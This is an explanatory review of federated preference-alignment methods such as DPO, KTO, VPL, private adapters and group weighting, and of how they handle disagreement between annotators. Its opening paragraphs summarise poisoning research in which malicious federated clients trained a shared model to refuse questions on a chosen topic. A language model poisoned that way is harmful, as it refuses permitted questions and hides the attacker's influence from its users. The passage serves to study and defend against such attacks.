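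Evidence of such attacks comes from related kinds of training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), 1% to 20% of the clients in federated instruction tuning were malicious and tried to make the shared model refuse questions on a chosen topic. The model refused more often when more clients were malicious. For preference data stored in one place, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that small amounts of false data can distort a model considerably. Neither result measures how many malicious clients it would take to corrupt federated DPO.

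The usual defences discount unusual updates, which is a problem when honest clients disagree. Suppose two hospitals send +0.88 and a third sends −0.88. Taking the median instead of the mean gives +0.88, which protects the model if the third hospital is an attacker but ignores its doctors' preference if they just like long letters. Jiang and colleagues say that no existing method can reliably tell these cases apart.

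### Scores or comparisons in federated training

Spadea and Seneviratne's experiment is the closest test of scores against comparisons in this setting. It compared DPO with KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad. They tried seven ways of combining the clients' updates on three benchmarks, and KTO did better in all 21 cases. With plain averaging, for example, the model trained with KTO refused 15.8% of harmful requests and the one trained with DPO refused 12.5%. They also trained KTO on data that DPO can't use, by reassigning the labelled answers to clients at random so that the two answers from a pair could end up on different devices. KTO still did better in 20 of the 21 cases.

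However, this experiment compared training methods, not ways of collecting judgements. Spadea and Seneviratne made the good and bad labels by splitting existing comparisons, so nobody scored an answer on its own. The 21 cases also aren't independent, because they share training data and the same three benchmarks.

Comparisons don't need to be corrected for each user's leniency. If users rated single answers instead, their leniency would affect the labels, and a server that never sees the labels couldn't correct for it. Each phone would have to do so using only its own user's few ratings.

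## Which methods allow for differences between annotators?

A few labels reveal little about the person who supplied them. Suppose again that doctors choose the longer of two letters half the time on average, and that individual doctors' rates typically differ from this average by 11 points. To predict how often a new doctor will choose the longer letter, the hospital could use the average for all doctors, the new doctor's own comparisons, or a weighted mixture of the two. The table shows the typical error of each prediction, in percentage points:

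| Comparisons from the new doctor | Average for all doctors | Own comparisons only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 21.8 | 9.9 |
| 19 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Until this doctor has supplied 19 comparisons, other doctors' choices predict the doctor's preferences better than the doctor's own choices do. The best mixture of the two gives the doctor's m comparisons a weight of m/(m + 19), so it starts close to the average and moves toward the doctor's own choices as labels arrive. Most methods that allow for differences between annotators try to do something similar with a language model, training most of it on everyone's labels and fitting only a small part to each person or group.

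### Hidden types of annotator

Shirali and colleagues' correction keeps a single model and requires only a record of which labels came from the same person. In *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that annotators belong to a few unrecorded types, and they train a model for each type.

If each annotator makes only a limited number of comparisons between two outputs, those comparisons can't in general identify the different types of annotator, however many annotators there are. The types can be identified if annotators instead choose among three outputs or rank them.

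Suppose half the doctors at one hospital give medium letters a reward 2 higher than short ones, and long letters a reward 2 higher than medium ones, while the other half have the reverse preferences. At a second hospital, no doctor cares about length. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, a doctor choosing the best of three letters picks each one with probability proportional to e raised to its reward.

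| Each doctor judges once | Two opposed types | No preference |
|---|---|---|
| Short against medium | 50% choose short | 50% choose short |
| Medium against long | 50% choose medium | 50% choose medium |
| Short against long | 50% choose short | 50% choose short |
| Best of all three | 44% short, 12% medium, 44% long | 33% each |

Opposed types cancel exactly in every pair, because σ(2) and σ(−2) add up to 1, but not in the three-way choice, where the medium letter does badly because it is nobody's favourite. At the first hospital, medium got 12% of the three-way choices and short got 44%. If the doctors there were all of one type, medium would win only 21% of its comparisons with short. It wins half, so there must be more than one type. This inference depends on the formula for three-way choices being right, and doctors have to read three letters instead of two.

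Codes that link each doctor's labels also help, since repeated judgements can be used to distinguish doctors with opposing preferences from doctors with none. But with only a few comparisons per person, some different populations still can't be distinguished. For example, in one population, half the people might choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. In another, 32% might always choose A, 32% might always choose B, and the rest might choose either with equal probability. With up to three comparisons of A and B per person, both populations produce the same expected distribution of answers. With four, 32.8% of people in the first population and 34.3% in the second would be expected to choose A every time.

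Saravanan and colleagues say their question is more basic. They ask whether disagreement reflects lasting differences at all or comes partly from forcing people to choose. Three-way choices alone don't answer this, because a doctor who likes all three letters equally still has to pick one.

To find the types, Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between sorting annotators and training models, a procedure that statisticians call expectation-maximization:

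1. Start with several slightly different copies of the model, one per type, and a guess at how common each type is.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable their choices are under each model, and multiply by that type's share of the population. Rescaled to add up to 1, these numbers are the annotator's chances of belonging to each type.
3. Train each model with DPO on everyone's comparisons, giving each comparison a weight equal to the chance that its annotator belongs to that model's type. Then update the shares.
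4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this method as one of several recent extensions of DPO that infer annotator types and train a model for each. A developer who needs a single model can combine these models in a way that minimizes the largest loss to any type from sharing one.

The sorting step is unreliable when people supply few labels. Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator who prefer opposite responses on every pair, and each type chooses its preferred response 73% of the time. Even with perfect models, the procedure would put 27% of annotators in the wrong type if each supplied one comparison, 12% with five comparisons and 1% with 21. If the types differ on only one pair in ten, the procedure needs about ten times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. DPO can also make early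 sorting mistakes hard to undo. It fits single labels with near certainty, so each model may come to fit the comparisons it was first given almost perfectly, whoever made them.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer labels for each model. If the hospital has 1,000 comparisons and one type makes up 5% of its doctors, that type's model learns from about 50.

### Small selectors

FedBiscuit (Wu et al., 2024) has each client train a binary selector, because training several language models on every phone would take a lot of computation. The selector is a frozen language model with a small trainable adapter. It reads two answers and outputs which one is better. The server averages the adapters, as in ordinary federated learning, but it groups clients with similar preferences, and each group trains its own selector.

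The server then has the main model write pairs of answers, labels them with the selectors, and runs DPO on the labeled pairs. Clients don't have to generate text or train the main model. The server can label any number of pairs, but the extra labels add no new opinions, as with the probe that spread 500 labels over 50,000 pairs.

FedBiscuit needs only comparisons, not information about who the clients are. But in its basic form, it uses the groups' selectors to train one final model, which can still go against the preferences of a group that disagrees with the others.

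### Inferred user profiles

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no fixed list of types. It summarizes each user's preferences in a short list of numbers, z, and predicts the user's choices with the help of this profile. An encoder, a small network that reads the user's comparisons, estimates z and how uncertain it is. In training, the loss for one user is:

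loss = −log P(the user's choices, given z) + λ · KL(profile, prior)

The prior describes the expected distribution of profiles before the encoder has seen any labels, usually a normal curve centred on zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) adds a penalty for moving away from the prior, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The penalty on a user's profile doesn't depend on how many comparisons the user has made, while the benefit of a good profile grows with each one. Suppose z is a single number, with helpfulness enthusiasts at +2 and harmlessness enthusiasts at −2. With a standard normal prior and λ = 1, a profile centered at +2 with a standard deviation of 1 adds 2 to the loss. If knowing the profile raises the predicted probability of each choice from 50% to 73%, it reduces the loss by 0.38 per comparison. Over twenty comparisons the reduction is 7.6, which exceeds the penalty, but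 over five it is only 1.9, so the loss is lower if every profile stays near zero. This failure is called posterior collapse, and it leaves the profiles with no information about the users.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues address this problem by replacing the standard prior with a mixture of other clients' profiles, with weights that each client learns. In the example, if half the mixture lies at +2 and half at −2, the penalty for a profile at +2 is at most 0.69, so two comparisons are enough to justify that profile. The server also sorts the profiles into groups after each round, and an extra loss pulls each client towards its group's typical profile and keeps the groups apart. Finally, the server trains a language model with DPO. Both the model and the selector that labels its training pairs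 take a profile as an extra input.

Koo and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's assistant dialogues, using the conflicting helpfulness and harmlessness clients described earlier. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against those of an untrained baseline. These are the win rates for a model with 2 billion parameters:

| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
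|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| VPL with a standard prior | 66.8% | 89.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| VPL with the repairs | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

Every method did worse when there were more clients with less data each, but the repaired version still did best. It also worked for new clients, whose profiles the encoder inferred without further training. In a test that trained on ten clients and held out ten others, its helpfulness win rate was 65.3% for the original clients and 63.2% for the new ones. The corresponding rates for VPL with a standard prior were 56.2% and 49.3%.

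However, it isn't clear that the profiles caused these gains. In the published formula, the selector scores answers A and B, then adds an adjustment to each score that depends only on the user's profile. The adjustment for a given user is therefore the same whatever the answers contain. It can make the selector favour whichever answer comes first, but it can't make it favour helpful answers for one user and harmless ones for another, because that would require the profile to interact with the content of the answers. Either the formula omits something or the gains have another source. VPL with a standard prior also beat FedBiscuit by about 15 points on helpfulness with ten clients, which is surprising if its profiles had collapsed.

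The fixes also reveal more about each user, because the server sends clients' profiles to other clients as part of the prior. Each profile is only 256 bytes, but it summarizes the preferences that users kept on their phones for privacy.

### A shared model with a personal part

Another approach gives each client some parameters of its own. Jiang and Sarkar propose a version of federated DPO in which every client trains both the shared model and a private low-rank adapter. The adapter adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

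new matrix = W + BA

If W is 768 × 768, B can be 768 × 8 and A can be 8 × 768. The correction then has 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in W. After each round, clients send the server their updates to W but keep A and B.

The two hospitals that want opposite letter lengths show how this helps. Suppose the log-odds of a short letter are the sum of a shared number and a private one, both starting at 0. After one training step with the earlier settings, both numbers are +0.50 at the short-letter hospital and −0.50 at the other. The server averages the shared numbers back to 0, but each hospital keeps its private number. After ten rounds of one step each, the shared number is still 0, while each hospital's own model favours its preferred length by 9.6 to 1. Without the private numbers, both hospitals would still have the model they started with.

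Jiang and Sarkar prove a convergence bound much like Jiang's for ordinary federated DPO, except that it includes only the differences between clients' gradients that the adapters can't capture. It also has an extra term for adapters that haven't finished training. A larger adapter can capture more of the differences but is harder to train in a few steps, so the best size balances these two effects.

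The remaining differences aren't guaranteed to be smaller, because the argument requires different clients' adapters to change the model in similar directions, and adapters trained separately may not do so. An adapter also can't absorb differences in parts of the model it isn't attached to. Because the proof builds on Jiang's, it has the same unexplained step.

The experiment reused Jiang's set-up of five clients with 120 comparisons each. On Reddit answers, private adapters reduced the final gradient from about 0.2 to 0.02, but accuracy was 80% with them and 82% without. On assistant dialogues, accuracy was about 95% with adapters and 92% without. Jiang and Sarkar measured accuracy on the same comparisons they used for training, so neither result shows that the learned preferences apply to new answers. They also divided the comparisons among clients at random, which leaves little for the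 adapters to personalize. Each client's adapters had about 147,000 parameters, over 1,000 per comparison. Adapters that large can memorize a client's labels, and averaging with other clients can't reduce this because the adapters never leave the device.

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides the model the other way round. Clients share a low-rank adapter and keep the language model's final layer private. Each client also has a private reward head, a small component that scores answers explicitly, because the researchers found that DPO's implicit rewards generalize poorly. They report that plain DPO performs much worse in federated training when clients' data differ, and that their method raised average accuracy by up to 4.80%.

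Sending only an adapter uses far less bandwidth than sending the whole model. Jiang and Sarkar object that a shared adapter has to represent both the task and people's preferences, so averaging can blur the preferences. Their objection is reasonable, but they didn't test their method against FedPDPO.

### Adapting from a few examples

A developer can look for a starting point from which a few examples are enough to adapt a model to a new user, instead of giving each new user an untrained adapter. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) does this for an aligner, a lightweight model that adjusts another model's answers.

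Each client gives objectives such as helpfulness and safety weights that reflect how much it cares about them. The method multiplies each weight by the loss on that objective to find which objective most needs improvement. Suppose the loss is 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.9 on safety. A client with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets weighted losses of 0.40 and 0.18, so helpfulness comes first. A client with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gets weighted losses of 0.15 and 0.63, so safety comes first.

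The method groups clients with the same order of priorities, then subdivides the groups by how much each objective needs to change. Within a group, each client's update may slightly worsen a less urgent objective but not the client's most urgent one. In the last stage, clients repeatedly adapt the shared starting point to a few of their own examples, and the server adjusts that starting point so that the next adaptation works better.

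A new client joins a group and adapts the group's starting point with 20 examples. Yang and colleagues had a reward model rate the resulting answers on each objective and combined the ratings using the client's weights:

| Model and data | FSPO | One starting point for all | A starting point per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, assistant dialogues | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
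| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. The advantage over a single starting point is smaller when both methods use the same number of training rounds. It averaged 3.3 points on the assistant dialogues and 1.8 on UltraFeedback across several checkpoints. In a separate test, grouping clients by priorities instead of directly by their weights raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.72.

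A phone user could realistically provide twenty examples, but the method also needs to know how much weight the user gives each objective, and it needs separate feedback on each one. Few people could say whether they care 60% or 80% about helpfulness, and a user who only picks the better answer provides neither the weights nor the separate feedback.

Singh and colleagues' few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) avoids collecting real people's labels for the initial training by generating preferences for many synthetic users. It trains a model to adapt to each synthetic user from a few examples, in the hope that it will adapt to real users the same way. Yang and colleagues object that synthetic users may not reproduce people's subtler tastes in style and tone. In their tests, FSPO improved the Llama model on assistant dialogues from 0.72 to 0.78, but on UltraFeedback it barely changed the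 Qwen model, which scored 0.37 before training.

With so few labels, it makes sense to learn as few parameters as possible for each user. Twenty comparisons might be enough to estimate how much someone values brevity and a friendly tone, but not to train 147,000 parameters. *FaST* (2025) automatically discovers high-level features of answers in the data and uses them to personalize a model with very few parameters. It had the best overall performance on two datasets designed for users with only a few annotations.

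### Weighting groups in one shared model

The remaining methods keep one model for everyone and change how much each group influences it. They use reinforcement learning with PPO rather than DPO. This makes weighting easy because each group can assign a reward to every new answer, and the server can combine the rewards before updating the model.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several ways of combining different groups' preferences. The researchers used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and treated each country as a client. The model either predicted what share of people would choose each option or ranked the options by popularity. It received a reward from each client for predictions close to the answers of that country's population.

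Averaging the rewards gives every country equal weight, so the model can improve the average while neglecting a country with unusual views. Using only the lowest reward protects the worst-off country but ignores the others. The adaptive scheme gives more weight to countries that the model has served badly so far. If h is a country's past average reward, its weight is proportional to:

e^((1 − h) / 0.1)

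With past rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, three countries would get weights of 21%, 21% and 58%. But if the rewards are already similar enough, the scheme switches to a plain average. It measures similarity with a fairness index:

index = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

The index is 1 when all groups get the same reward. For the three countries it is 0.996. The 2025 evaluation switches to averaging when the index reaches 0.9, so it wouldn't use the adaptive weights here. It uses them only when the standard deviation of the groups' rewards is more than a third of the mean.

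Adaptive weighting and averaging often tied, probably because the model's fairness index started high. On two of the three measures for predicting shares, it was 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive scheme would have been averaging almost from the start.

The index was lower for rankings. When Srewa and colleagues trained with a score that gives more credit for placing the top options correctly, adaptive weighting reached an average of 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for averaging. But its score for the worst-off country was 0.45, compared with 0.47 for averaging. Their discussion gives 0.61 as the worst-off country's score, but their results list it as the average.

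In Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki's *APPA* (2026), the switch to averaging comes at 0.99, so the adaptive weights are active more often. The largest gain came when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked answers to the international survey:

| | Average over countries | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| Averaging | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| Lowest reward only | 0.475 | 0.420 |
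| Adaptive weighting | 0.511 | 0.461 |

The worst-off country's score is 28% higher with adaptive weighting than with averaging, but only 6% higher than before training. Much of the gain comes from avoiding the drop that averaging caused. For the other models and tasks, the gain over averaging was mostly between 2% and 22%. Using only the lowest reward did worse even for the country it was meant to protect, perhaps because each update ignored useful information in the other countries' rewards.

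Adaptive weighting helped little where groups differed most. When the same Gemma model ranked survey answers for American demographic groups, averaging gave a mean score of 0.518 and a worst-group score of 0.309. Adaptive weighting raised the worst-group score to 0.315 but lowered the mean to 0.503. If two groups want opposite rankings, no set of weights can satisfy both with one answer. A high fairness index doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves groups well, because the index equals 1 even when the model serves every group equally badly.

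A developer can also weight groups in DPO. Group robust preference optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives more weight to groups with a higher loss, although Srewa and colleagues note that it needs all the data in one place. However, careless annotators also produce labels that no model can predict, so a group may gain weight because its labels are bad rather than because the model serves it poorly.

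All these methods require known groups and enough data to estimate each group's preferences. They can keep the patients of a large hospital from outvoting those of a small clinic, but they can't detect disagreement between two doctors in the same clinic.

### When one shared model is better

If repeated judgements show that most disagreement between a hospital's doctors is noise, the hospital should pool their labels, because a separate model for each doctor would mainly learn that doctor's mistakes.

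Even lasting disagreement doesn't always call for personalization. A doctor who consistently prefers letters without a warning may be wrong, and a private adapter would preserve the error that other doctors' labels might have corrected. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that private adapters can preserve harmful or biased preferences, and the server can't inspect them. The person who judges an output also isn't always the person it affects, since patients have to understand the letters that doctors compare.

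A shared model is also the only option when several people receive the same text, such as a hospital's public advice page. Training one still requires weighing people's preferences against each other. *The Sign Estimator* proposes a simple change to how a reward model pools comparisons, which gives strong preferences more weight relative to weak ones.

The hospital can ask doctors directly about some of their preferences. A doctor can choose a setting for short, medium or long letters in a few seconds, and the hospital can include that setting in the language model's prompt. Inferring the same preference would take dozens of comparisons. Learned personalization is more useful when people can recognize an answer they prefer but can't easily describe their preference.

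### How realistic are the annotators?

The experiments mostly used simulated differences between people, even when the labels were human:

| Method | Where the differences came from |
|---|---|
| VPL with the repairs | Half the clients got helpfulness data and half got harmlessness data |
| Private adapters | A random division of one dataset |
| Grouped starting points | Weights on fixed objectives, with a reward model as judge |
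| FSPO | Synthetic users |
| Adaptive weighting | A small model's predictions of survey answers |

Some of these set-ups make personalization look easier than it is. Koo and colleagues had two types of client, and their method sorted profiles into the same number of groups. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also came from different kinds of conversation, because annotators collected many of the harmlessness comparisons by trying to provoke harmful answers. An encoder could therefore separate the clients by topic without learning their preferences. Real doctors would all judge similar letters, and they might differ in how much they care about length, tone and detail.

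Simulated users also tend to be consistent, which can make personalization look more useful than it is. Real people often change their minds about chatbot answers within days, so a profile built from one day's labels may not fit the next day's. The random division in Jiang and Sarkar's experiment, by contrast, makes personalization look less useful than it might be.

The survey data come from real people and include disagreements between countries and demographic groups. But the model only predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, and nobody judged its writing. Srewa and colleagues warn that satisfying different groups at once may be unusually easy on the international survey, and they list dialogue and summaries as future work.

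*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* offers some evidence from real annotators that personal parameters can help. To check whether they help with its own doctors, the hospital could train a personalized model and compare its accuracy with a shared model's on comparisons each doctor made at least several days later. It should then repeat the test using another doctor's profile or adapter for each doctor. If accuracy hardly changes after the swap, the personal parameters haven't captured what distinguishes the doctors. With ten doctors and 100 later comparisons from each, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 1.5 points, so the test could detect a difference of five points but probably not one of two.
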